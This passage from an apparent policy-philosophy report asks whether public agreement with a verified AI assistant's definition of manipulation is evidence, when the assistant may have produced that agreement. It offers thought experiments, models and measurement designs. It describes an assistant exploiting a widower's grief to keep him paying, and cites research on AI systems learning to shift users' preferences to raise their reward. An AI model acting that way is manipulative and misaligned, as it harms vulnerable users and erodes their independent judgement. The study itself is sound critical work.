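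Institutions also don't have to wait for public opinion to change. American courts have held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or telephone company. Vitiello argues that these decisions let technological innovation determine how much privacy the Fourth Amendment protects, since anyone who carries a mobile phone has to share information with the network operator. Legal protection weakened because people's conduct changed, although surveys suggest they still expected privacy. Similarly, a regulator could treat continued use of an assistant as consent to everything its definition of harm permits, even if most users disliked the appeals. The Supreme Court limited this rule in 2018, when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of where a phone has been.

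## If the public comes to agree with the definition, has anything gone wrong?

In the earlier example, acceptance of the assistant's definition of manipulation rose from 40 to 75 per cent in ten years. Suppose the developer cites the later survey as evidence that the definition is right. A critic could answer with a short argument:

1. The developer offers public agreement as evidence for the definition.
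2. People agree because the system has been in wide use.
3. They would also have come to agree with a worse definition if the system had used one.
4. So their agreement is not evidence that the definition is right.

The argument relies on the rule that an observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose somebody thinks the definition is as likely to be good as bad. If a good definition had an 80 per cent chance of winning this much agreement and a bad one had a 20 per cent chance, the survey should raise their confidence that the definition is good to 80 per cent. If both had an 80 per cent chance, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

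Even if the argument succeeds, the definition may still be right. The developer loses one reason for believing in it and may have others.

### Testing the premises

The developer could instead argue that public acceptance matters in itself, either because people are entitled to live under standards they accept, correct or not, or because a standard for how assistants treat people is correct simply because people accept it. The critic's argument does not affect either claim, because neither uses agreement as evidence that the definition is correct. The critic would have to argue that acceptance of this kind lacks authority, as philosophers who write about adaptive preferences do.

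Use of the assistant may have caused only part of the agreement. The 40 per cent who accepted the definition at the start did not learn it from the assistant, so their agreement carries as much weight as it did then, although the assistant may have stopped some of them from changing their minds later. Unrelated events could also explain some of the 35-point rise since then.

The answer depends mostly on whether a worse definition would have won as much public agreement. The simulation equations of Tomašev and colleagues suggest when it would. This report's own calculation with those equations keeps AI influence and learning at their earlier values, starts the public at 1, and places the definition at d instead of 0. If the environment stays at 1, the public settles at (2d + 1)/3, so the remaining disagreement is (1 − d)/3. That is 0.17 for a definition at 0.5, 0.33 for one at 0, and 0.67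 for one at −1. Worse definitions still leave more disagreement, but every gap is a third of its original size and therefore harder to detect. If institutions only follow opinion, the disagreement falls to zero for every d, and nobody could use a long-run survey to tell a decent definition from an atrocious one.

A very bad definition would probably injure people in ways they noticed, or drive users away, so 75 per cent agreement is reasonable evidence that the definition does not permit anything like theft. It is much weaker evidence that the narrow definition is better than the developer's other option, which would also have forbidden exploiting a bereavement.

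### What the developer could reply

One reply is that all moral beliefs have causes, such as parents, friends, books and experience, so if having a cause discredited a belief, it would discredit all of them. The critic can accept this, because the argument is about causes that would have produced the belief whether or not it had merit. A woman who turns against a sales practice after it costs her brother his savings is responding to something that would not have happened if the practice were harmless. Getting used to something is different, because people get used to bad treatment as well as good.

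This answer also counts against much of ordinary upbringing, since a child whose parents approved of beating children would quite likely have grown up approving of it too. To be consistent, the critic should trust inherited beliefs less until the people who hold them have encountered something that could have changed their minds, such as a family that does things differently. Most adults have had some experience of this kind, but people who have only ever dealt with assistants that share one definition may not have.

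The developer could also reply that every alternative shapes norms. A stricter definition would also shift public opinion towards itself, and without assistants, people would learn what to tolerate from salesmen, advertisements and one another. But this reply strengthens the critic's argument about evidence. If several definitions could each become performatively stable, meaning that each would best fit the opinion its own use had produced, then majority support for one would be no reason to prefer it to the others. The reply does defeat the cruder complaint that the developer does wrong merely by influencing what people think, so the critic has to explain what is wrong with this particular influence.

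A third reply is that some values deserve to be entrenched. Hardly anyone regrets that most people now reject slavery without weighing up the alternative, so lasting acceptance without much reflection is not always a fault. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2014) observes that people typically begin making a constitution by reflecting on abuses they have suffered and must prevent in future. Their reasons for protecting certain values come from those abuses, and would hold even if the values were unpopular. A developer who wants similar protection for the narrow definition needs a reason of the same kind, and ten years of public acceptance does not provide one.

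### Preferences that adjust to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. An earlier version of his chapter, *Sour grapes* (1982), presents them as a problem for utilitarians who want society to satisfy people's wants. On their view, nothing seems to be lost by keeping the grapes from a fox who does not want them. But his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him, since he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Likewise, if people stopped minding an assistant's appeals to loneliness because they had no way to avoid them, their indifference cannot justify the appeals.

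Richard Holton adds, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction could not guide any decision. Likewise, a forecast that the public would eventually accept either of two definitions would not help a developer choose between them.

Holton also notes that the fox in the fable is mistaken, because the grapes are not sour, but a fox who simply stopped wanting them would not be. Users of the assistant could change in either way. Some might come to believe that its appeals do no harm, which lonely people's bank statements could disprove. Others might stop minding the appeals. They would have no false belief to correct, so if something has gone wrong, it must be in how their attitude changed.

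Elster saw nothing wrong with people deliberately adjusting what they want, which he called character planning. For example, a woman too frail to travel might set out to take more interest in her garden. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) rejects three ways of distinguishing this from what the fox does. The first appeals to causation, but both processes have causes. The second appeals to a lack of conscious thought, but people usually get hungry or sleepy without planning to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. The third is that character planning follows people's preferences about what to want, but those can adapt too. The widower might wish he were less touchy about his wife's birthday only because everyone now finds such touchiness silly.

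Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences result from covert influence. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain a person's preference once the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and people leave wanting some. If they learn about the trick, they either find another reason to want ice cream or disown the desire. Either way, the trick no longer explains what they sincerely want. Colburn argues that people under covert influence have not really decided for themselves what is valuable.

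By this test, entrenchment would be a problem in some people's cases and not in others. Some users might start objecting again if they learned that they had stopped only because every company makes such appeals. Others might say that they got used to the appeals, as swimmers get used to cold water, and are glad they did. The explanation for why they stopped objecting remains true after they learn it, so the influence on them was not covert.

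Other writers are at least as concerned with what people end up accepting. Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, on LibreTexts, explains that the economist Amartya Sen rejected happiness as a measure of wellbeing partly because people in terrible conditions can learn to take pleasure in "small mercies". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* mentions very sick people who believe their health is fine.

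Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished and apparently felt no anger about their situation. After a government awareness programme, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum uses such cases to reject two extreme positions. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal weight, so by its standard, little in the village needed to change. Under Platonism, what is good does not depend on what people want, so it would not matter that these women were pleased with the improvements and would not have gone back.

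That fact also helps answer the charge that such programmes simply brainwash people. The programme influenced the women, but they had lived both ways and could compare them. Most users of a long-established assistant could not make such a comparison, although older people who remembered life before it might.

Robeyns quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher Serene Khader. A preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have arisen in better ones. Tolerance of an occasional mawkish reminder would not meet this definition, but tolerance of appeals that keep lonely people paying for something they cannot afford might.

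Khader also warns that outsiders can mistake a reasonable trade-off for a distorted preference. The widower may know exactly what the assistant is doing and keep paying because it is the best company he can get. She therefore recommends talking with the people concerned before drawing conclusions. LibreTexts also reports that David Clark, who works on development, finds only limited evidence that adaptation is common.

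### When expectations change the harm itself

In the cases discussed so far, public opinion changed but the definition became no better or worse. But some harms are response-dependent, meaning that they exist partly because people expect or resent certain treatment. Reading a colleague's letters wrongs her if the office treats letters as private, but not if everyone has agreed to share an inbox. If expectations changed enough, an incorrect definition that permitted such reading could become correct.

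Bodily injuries are different. The women in Andhra Pradesh were malnourished whether or not they thought so. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage from a Rabindranath Tagore story that describes an intermediate case. A doctor is upset by the unsanitary women's quarters of a house and assumes that they cause the women constant pain. The narrator, a wife who lived there, replies that neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard, and so does not hurt them. Low expectations had removed the pain, but the rooms were still unsanitary, and she still calls the women's situation unjust.

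A small original calculation separates seeming correct from becoming correct. Let V be where the public draws the line on manipulation, with the definition at 0, and let r be the share of the harm that depends on public expectations. Suppose the correct line was at 1 originally. It is now at

L = (1 − r) + rV.

V is the definition's apparent error, measured against public opinion, and L is its real error.

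| Share of the harm that depends on expectations | Real error before the public moves (V = 1) | Real error after two-thirds of the shift (V = 0.33) | Real error at full agreement (V = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half (r = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All (r = 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |

Full agreement makes the definition correct only in the last row. Even there, the definition was wrong while people still minded, and anyone it hurt then still has a legitimate complaint.

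It is hard to say what r would be for the widower. The money he loses does not depend on anyone's expectations, but his hurt at hearing his wife's birthday used to sell him a subscription probably does. Exploiting his grief may also be wrong in itself, and whether it is depends on what makes an act wrong.

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, if using a man's grief to keep him paying is wrong, it is still wrong when nobody minds, and a public that comes to accept it has stopped recognizing a wrong. Realists can also accept that some harms depend on how people respond to an act. For example, a fixed rule against causing needless distress forbids different acts in societies that find different things distressing.

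Constructivists hold that what is right depends on what people would accept under suitable conditions, which usually include being well informed and free from pressure. Few constructivists think actual acceptance is enough to make the narrow definition correct, so they can discount public agreement that the system itself produced.

Informed people may still disagree because of where they started. After equally careful thought, a woman who grew up with the assistant might accept the narrow definition and her grandfather might reject it. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but a constructivist may have to say that each is right from their own standpoint, unless something in the conditions favours one of them.

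### How a change in values can be legitimate

Another approach is to judge how values change instead of what they change into. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not.

Ammann's examples all concern a harmless taste, the love of jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts, and eventually loves it. A cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make Elsa love jazz. Because the taste is harmless, if something went wrong for Elsa, it was in how she came to have it. Ammann suggests that what matters is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. In a third case, a recommendation algorithm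 run for profit shows Finley one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers this case partly legitimate and partly not. She regards her account as a starting point.

The widower is most like Finley. He chose the assistant, but he never set out to reconsider what manipulation is. He can cancel his subscription if he dislikes what it is doing to him, but he cannot by himself reverse a change in what his neighbours expect. Anyone applying Ammann's account to public norms therefore has to ask whether people can change course together, which requires laws, open debate and rival products as well as the ability to cancel.

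Ammann warns that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that held back a growing objection to exploiting loneliness would prevent a legitimate change. She argues that this is a harm because it takes away people's freedom to develop their own values. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have been wrong about morality so often that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

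This could happen through "value collapse", an idea Ammann takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people state a value exactly, they tend to notice what the statement covers and overlook the rest, so they become less likely to discover what it left out. A university that measures learning by average grades may stop noticing curiosity. A formal definition of harm states a value extremely exactly, so value collapse could help explain why people might come to look only for lies and omissions. Ammann does not think exactness always has this effect, and she grants that it is useful. Grades let universities compare students, and a proof requires an exact definition.

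The test concerns only the process, so an illegitimate change can have a good result. Ammann accepts this. She would refuse to press a button that magically turned everyone against war, unless the process somehow gave everyone a real chance to back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

### Whose preferences should an AI system serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a mathematical version of the problem. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the AI system does. Carroll and colleagues instead let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best for the system by the standards of every θ the person could reach.

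In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's approval at each moment will convert him and keep him converted. This outcome seems clearly bad, but the same numbers could describe exercise that Bob hates until he gets used to it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which outcome is right.

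They compare eight criteria for what a system should aim at, and suggest that their model could also describe how a whole society's preferences change. The table applies the criteria to the assistant, which is not one of their examples. It assumes that the public would rather not have the assistant at the start, but would rather keep it ten years later.

| Criterion | Whose judgement counts | Is the assistant acceptable? |
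|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The public's at each moment | Yes, if it stays in use long enough |
| Final reward | The public's at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | The public's at the start | No |
| Natural shifts | The public's as it would have developed without the assistant | Depends on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The public's at each moment, but the system must not change how it develops | No |
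| Myopic reward | The public's now, ignoring the future | No at first, yes later |
| Privileged reward | A standard chosen in advance | Depends on the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every public that could arise | No |

A developer who relies on the survey in year ten is using the final reward, which Carroll and colleagues describe as giving a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Using the public's initial judgement has a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will bring him back to his conspiracy theories whenever he starts to doubt them. Asking Bob again may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained. A developer who consulted the public every five years could have the same problem.

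The remaining criteria also have drawbacks. Using the preferences people would have had without the system means giving up on AI that helps them improve those preferences. Requiring every possible public to prefer the system to inaction may leave inaction as the only option. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight criteria either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

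In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise between a person's present and future values, which may differ. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child should think of themselves as a group made up of their present self and the parent they might become. Extending this to a society would require deciding how much weight to give earlier and later publics. If every person counted equally, the later publics of a long-lived system would eventually outnumber the original one, so a system could become acceptable by lasting long enough.

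Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that learn to change people because doing so earns a higher score. An assistant with a fixed definition of harm may not have that incentive, and any shift in norms could be a side effect. But if developers chose definitions by how popular each became after ten years, they would tend to select the ones that changed people most.

### Two countries with the same survey result

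In each of two hypothetical countries, Norland and Sudland, 40 per cent of people accept the narrow definition at first and 75 per cent accept it ten years later.

In Norland, several assistants with different definitions of harm compete. One strict assistant never mentions a bereavement to a customer who is thinking of cancelling. People switch between assistants, a regulator publishes anonymised conversations, including the widower's, and bereaved customers describe their experiences at public meetings. After years of argument, most Norlanders decide that the strict assistant is too restrictive, because it changes the subject when they want to talk about someone who has died, and because people who dislike emotional appeals can easily avoid the other assistants.

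In Sudland, every assistant has used the narrow definition from the start. Conversations stay private, and people complain less over time because complaining achieves nothing. Most Sudlanders, when asked about the widower's conversation, say this is just how assistants talk.

Suppose a good definition had an 80 per cent chance of reaching 75 per cent agreement in either country. A bad one had a 20 per cent chance in Norland, where people could compare it with others, and a 70 per cent chance in Sudland. Someone who began with even odds that the definition was good should be 80 per cent confident in it after seeing Norland's survey, but only 53 per cent confident after Sudland's.

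Nussbaum, Colburn and Ammann would presumably all prefer Norland too, but for different reasons. Three changes to the story show how their reasons differ.

- A documentary shows the Sudlanders how they came to hold their view, and they keep it, saying that they do not mind having got used to the appeals.
- Every assistant in Sudland uses a strict definition that forbids exploiting bereavement, and people come to accept that one without meeting any alternative.
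- Norland has the same open debate, but lonely people there continue to fall into debt because of the appeals.

The table gives the verdict that each approach seems to support. The philosophers have not discussed these cases.

| Case | Is the agreement good evidence? | Free of covert influence (Colburn)? | Legitimate change (Ammann)? | Sound basis for policy (Nussbaum)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | Fairly good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
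| Sudland | Hardly any | Probably not | Mostly not | Doubtful |
| Sudland after the documentary | Hardly any | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Sudland with a strict definition | Hardly any | Probably not | Mostly not | Yes |
| Norland with debts | Fairly good, but the debts count against the definition | Yes | Yes | No |

After the documentary, the Sudlanders pass Colburn's test because they know why they hold their view and still hold it. Their agreement is poor evidence even so, since they have never tried anything else. Nussbaum and Ammann would judge the strict definition differently, because it protects people but reached them in the same way as the narrow one. They would also disagree about the debts, because Norlanders made up their own minds, but for Nussbaum, free discussion would not make it acceptable for some people to lose the means to live decently.

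One last change to the example separates realists from constructivists. Sixty years on, stricter assistants become available in Sudland. People there try them for several years, discuss them openly, and still prefer the narrow definition. Nobody falls into debt, and nobody feels hurt when an assistant mentions their dead husband or wife to stop them cancelling a subscription. Their agreement now passes Colburn's and Ammann's tests, and many constructivists would conclude that the definition has become correct for Sudland. A realist could still say that the Sudlanders are wrong about grief, but would need to show this with an argument about grief, since more surveys of Sudland could not show it.

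## Can the definition be tested or revised without relying on judgements it has shaped?

The assistant's proof is equally valid in Norland and Sudland because it doesn't depend on what people think of φ. The surveys also show 75 per cent agreement in both countries. An inspector who had only the proof and the latest survey could not tell which country had a problem.

An alarm that goes off when disagreement rises would not detect entrenchment, because entrenchment lowers disagreement. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in a standard alarm that goes off when a model's error rate rises. In tests on simulated data that responded to the model's own predictions, the alarm missed the change in every scenario because the feedback lowered the error rate.

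### What happens if the definition learns from the public

If the developer kept updating the definition from public feedback instead of freezing it, that feedback would still come from people whom the assistant has already influenced. In the earlier example where the public closes 10 per cent of the gap each year, the public's line has fallen to 0.35 after ten years. If the developer then adopts that line as the new definition, disagreement drops to zero and both stay at 0.35, because nothing in the example moves them back.

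Updating works better if people also learn from something outside opinion. In the equations by Tomašev and colleagues, a public whose environment stays at 1 returns to 1 once the assistant starts to learn from it. If institutions only follow opinion, and the assistant starts learning at the default rate after 100 steps, the public, the institutions and the definition all settle at about 0.41. (Both results are original calculations.)

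Learning from the public also carries a risk that a frozen definition avoids, the double counting that Qiu and colleagues model. Their trust matrix W records how much weight the AI and the N − 1 people give to one another's beliefs. Its only entries above zero are λ₁, the AI's weight on each person, and λ₂, each person's weight on the AI. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as a tenth as certain as its holder claims. Everyone's confidence then changes according to

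q(t+1) = p(t+1) + Wq(t),

where p is the confidence they have earned from their own measurements and q also includes what they have heard.

If one person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's confidence rises by λ₁ at the next step. The AI then passes λ₁λ₂ to each of the N − 1 people, including the person it came from, for a total of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If that total is greater than 1, the increase grows with every round trip, while people's own measurements add only a constant amount per step. The false answer the group settles on therefore depends mostly on the random errors in its earliest measurements.

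With one AI and a hundred people, weights of 0.1 on both sides are at this threshold. If both weights are 0.15, each round trip multiplies the echo by 2.25. But a larger group does not automatically cross the threshold, because people may trust an opinion less when it pools the views of more people. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a poll of five million people could sway someone less than a private talk with five friends.

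They also ran a simulation in which language models played all the parts. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy, acting as an adviser, read all the opinions and sent back a summary, and the hundred then revised their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, the average moved from 0.5, near the middle, to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The simulated people were copies of one model, were told how far to trust the adviser, and never saw new evidence, so real people could well behave differently.

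The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' ideas were in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and GPT models. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. A separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users found declines on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant. New versions also differ from old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials.

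A frozen definition doesn't echo people's views, but it can still pull their views towards it. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their equations suggest that people could count the same definition as evidence many times. Suppose the truth is at 1, the definition is at 0, and a woman gains one unit of evidence from her own experience each month. If she treats the definition as a single opinion worth 20 units, her estimate reaches 0.5 after 20 months and 0.9 after 180, and it keeps approaching the truth. If she treats each month's dealings with the assistant as new evidence worth half a unit, her estimate stays at 0.67 for life.

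### A remedy that needs an outside measure

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes another remedy, adaptive alignment, in which an assistant influences its users less when they are out of step with their environment. In slightly simplified notation,

change in α = −ηα(V − E)² + r(α₀ − α).

The first term reduces the assistant's influence, α, faster when the user's values, V, are further from the environment, E. The second returns α to its usual level, α₀. The numbers η and r set the speed of each.

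In a simulation of a sudden change in the environment, users of an assistant with a constant α of 0.8 stayed near their old values, while users of an adaptive assistant caught up. Reducing α alone left the assistant's estimate of its users near their old values, which drew them back once α recovered. Raising the assistant's learning rate at the same time largely prevented this. The paper warns that such rapid adjustments could cause oscillations, and that the idea may be hard to implement reliably.

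A verified assistant could use only part of this remedy, because its definition does not update. Its developer might reduce α by having it make fewer of the disputed appeals for a while. In an original calculation with the usual settings, E fixed at 1, and illustrative values of η = 1 and r = 0.1, the public settles at 0.58 instead of 0.33.

The formula works only if somebody can measure E independently of the assistant's influence. Where institutions follow opinion, V and E both move to the definition, so the gap between them closes and α returns to its usual level. The adaptive assistant would then behave as if nothing were wrong, even though the definition was completely entrenched.

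For the widower, an outside measure could include records of missed payments and visits to debt advisers. People would still have to agree that debt counts as a harm, but they could do that before the assistant is released. Hurt feelings are harder to measure this way, because the only evidence is usually what people report.

### Recording judgements before release

Before the assistant reaches people, researchers can at least show a large sample of them the widower's conversation and ask whether it was manipulative, whether other people would think so, and why. This is easy to do early and can't be done afterwards. The reasons may be the most useful part of the answers, because later readers can assess an argument even if they no longer share the feeling behind it.

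Such a record has limits. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that preserving data from before AI can keep a collection clean but "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it". A survey from the year of release shows what people thought then, but not what they would think ten years later if the assistant had never existed. Many people have also used unverified assistants for years, so a baseline survey taken today would miss some of the influence AI has already had.

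People's moral answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, about 6 to 20 per cent of the answers to the repeated pairs differed from the person's usual choice. Answers were least stable when the choice was hard.

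This noise makes some answers differ between two surveys even if nobody has changed their mind. About 11 per cent will differ if people depart from their usual answer at random 6 per cent of the time, and 32 per cent if they do so 20 per cent of the time. Noise also makes real changes look smaller. With random errors of 20 per cent, a true fall in disagreement of 10 points shows up as a fall of only 6, because some people on each side give the other side's answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each person about several similar scenes.

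Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, and found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed in ways that looked random. The same method could help detect entrenchment. Researchers could write many versions of the widower's conversation, varying whether the assistant lies, leaves something out, or mentions his wife, and how much money he loses. If people weighed all four at first but only lies and omissions ten years later, their idea of manipulation would have narrowed to fit the definition. A yes-or-no survey could show that approval had risen without revealing this narrowing.

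### Comparing groups with different exposure

To separate the assistant's effect from other changes, researchers need to compare its heavy users with people who have had less contact with it. Suppose 30 per cent of each group rejects the narrow definition before release. Five years later, 18 per cent of heavy users reject it, compared with 26 per cent of people who hardly use the assistant. Rejection has fallen by 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so researchers would attribute the 8-point gap to the difference in exposure.

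That estimate assumes that the groups would otherwise have moved alike. If heavy users were already becoming more tolerant and would have moved 7 points anyway, exposure explains only 5 of their 12 points. The estimate could also be too low. If the second group moved 4 points only because the assistant had changed advertising and the advice that friends give, the assistant's full effect on heavy users is 12 points, and the comparison leaves out a third of it. Surveys over several years before release would help show whether the groups had been moving together.

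The samples must also be large enough to distinguish the 8 points from zero. With separate samples of 1,000 people for each of the four percentages, the margin of error is about 5.4 points either way. With samples of 250, it is about 11, which is too large. If the four percentages describe people's usual views but a random 20 per cent of answers are wrong, the 8 points shrink to 4.8, and even samples of 1,000 are too small to distinguish the result from zero.

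A staggered release can separate the assistant's effect from that of outside events. A developer could release the assistant in one region each year for five years, in random order. If disagreement falls in each region after its own release date, the assistant is a more likely cause than a scandal or a new law, which would affect every region in the same year. However, some regions would wait years for a product that may be useful. People there would also be partly exposed before release, because they would read about the assistant and deal with companies that use it elsewhere. After the last release, no unexposed region would remain for comparison, although any generational effects would just be starting.

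Even a reliable estimate of 8 points does not establish entrenchment, because some of those people may have learned from experience that the appeals do little damage. Researchers could test this by giving some towns assistants with the narrow definition and other towns assistants with a strict one. If people in both groups moved 8 points towards their own assistant's definition, familiarity would be the best explanation. If people moved towards the strict definition but not the narrow one, they would seem to have learned something from experience about the definitions themselves. This would directly test the critic's premise that people would also have come to agree with a worse definition.

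### Measuring performative power

Researchers have already run randomised experiments on a large commercial system without its owner's help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged people's search results in the background and recorded how their clicks changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar extension could alter a chatbot's replies. Participants would have to agree to take part, and researchers might have to wait until the study ended to tell them which replies had changed.

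The search experiment measured performative power, a concept that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, introduced for competition regulators. Let z(u) describe what person u does now and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the firm took action f. Then

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist measures how different the two outcomes are, and E averages over chance. Since P is the largest effect any available action could have, the measured effect of a single action gives a lower bound on it. For example, Hardt and colleagues use earlier research on search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a 21 per cent increase over the usual click rate in second place.

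Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how to extend such results to a wider population. The search experiments found that consistently moving a top result down could cut its clicks by as much as 66 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of a site's search visitors come from Google, that the site is among the top two results for 70 per cent of those visits, and that the average effect on those visits is four-fifths of the maximum. Google can then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. Similarly, if 60 per cent of the public used an assistant, and it changed the verdicts of 10 per cent of its users on the widower's conversation, it would change the verdicts of at least 6 per cent of the public.

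The average effect can underestimate this power because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as in the earlier example of a divided public. The formula counts both shifts because it measures the distance between what each person did and what they would otherwise have done. Researchers cannot observe what the same person would otherwise have done, so they often measure the average effect and treat it as a minimum.

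Generalising from individual users to the public also assumes no interference, which means that the treatment of one person does not affect another. This is reasonable for search clicks over a short period, because people rarely see what others click on. It fails for public norms, which consist largely of what people expect from one another. If an extension changed the assistant for one woman in a town, researchers could measure the effect on her private judgement but not what would happen if all her neighbours had the same assistant. To measure that, they would have to assign whole towns or workplaces at random, and they would need many of them because people in one town tend to resemble one another.

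Hardt and colleagues also show, in a simple market model, that a monopoly has the most performative power, particularly if it can tailor its decisions to each person. With two firms offering perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. Both firms then apply the same standard, and neither can impose a stricter one because its customers would leave. For verified assistants, measuring each company's power separately could therefore be misleading. If ten companies share one definition, each may have little power alone even though the definition influences nearly everyone, so researchers should estimate what would happen if all ten changed it together.

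High performative power does not prove wrongdoing. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and say that inferring harm from power takes further argument. For example, an assistant that persuaded millions of people to check their bank statements would have great performative power without harming them.

### Detecting performative drift

If experiments on whole towns are too expensive, researchers might look for signs of influence in the data that assistants already produce. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term "performative drift" for changes that a deployed model causes in data, and distinguishes these from changes with external causes, such as an ageing population. Lee and Zrnic note that the two usually occur together in practice.

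Measuring a change rarely shows what caused it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) compares several measures on data with different kinds of drift and finds that none is enough alone. Some detect changes in the mix of cases but miss changes in how people judge the same case. If complaints about assistants fell, for example, companies might be appealing to users' loneliness less often, or people might mind the same appeals less. Asking people to judge the same set of conversations at different times would separate these possibilities, but would not show why their judgements had changed.

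Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a detector for performative drift, in which a model's labels change the cases it later receives. For a set period, the method replaces the model's labels with an arbitrary pattern, which it then reverses for the next period. If the labels influence later cases, some kinds of case should become more or less common as the labels change. Outside events are unlikely to follow the same pattern. In simulations, the detector usually detected performative drift when the effect was strong enough and the periods long enough, but it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without it.

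No real data sets had known performative drift, so the researchers added artificial drift to three ordinary ones. The detector did very well on data about water quality and loans, except when the drift was extremely weak. It failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.172 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Disputed appeals may also make up a small share of an assistant's conversations, so a detector for them could have the same problem.

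Gower-Winter and colleagues found that the detector also has to catch drift before the deployed model brings the data to a stable state, because none is left afterwards. In the earlier example, the public moves 0.1 towards the definition in the first year, about 0.04 in the tenth and 0.01 in the twentieth. A detector installed in year twenty would find almost no drift, although the public had already moved most of the way to the definition.

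The method also requires deliberate mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge may sometimes be unethical. A developer of a verified assistant should not let it lie to some users to see whether they get used to being lied to. Alternating between the narrow definition and a stricter one would be safer, since conversations that satisfy the stricter definition also satisfy the narrow one, but the developer would have to verify both versions. Norms may also take years to form and fade, so the effects of one definition would carry over into the next period. Comparing different towns avoids this problem but brings back the expense.

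### Rules for revising a verified definition

Studies can expose a problem, but someone must be responsible for acting on what they find. A regulator could make certificates expire, require reviews at fixed dates, or keep rival definitions in use. Nobody has tried these rules on a widely used verified assistant, so the following assessment is based on argument and the earlier models.

An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep the definition. Without one, the definition stays in force unless somebody changes it, and redoing the proofs takes a lot of work. The table uses the earlier assumption that the public's view of harm moves 10 per cent of the remaining way towards the definition each year.

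| Certificate lasts | Share of the distance closed before the first renewal | Renewals in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 10 |
| 5 years | 41% | 4 |
| 10 years | 65% | 2 |

Renewing the certificate more often would reveal the shift earlier but cost more. It would achieve little if a survey of current opinion were enough for renewal, because Sudland's definition would pass more easily each time. A regulator could instead ask for the estimated effect of exposure, records of injuries, and an answer to the objections that people raised before release.

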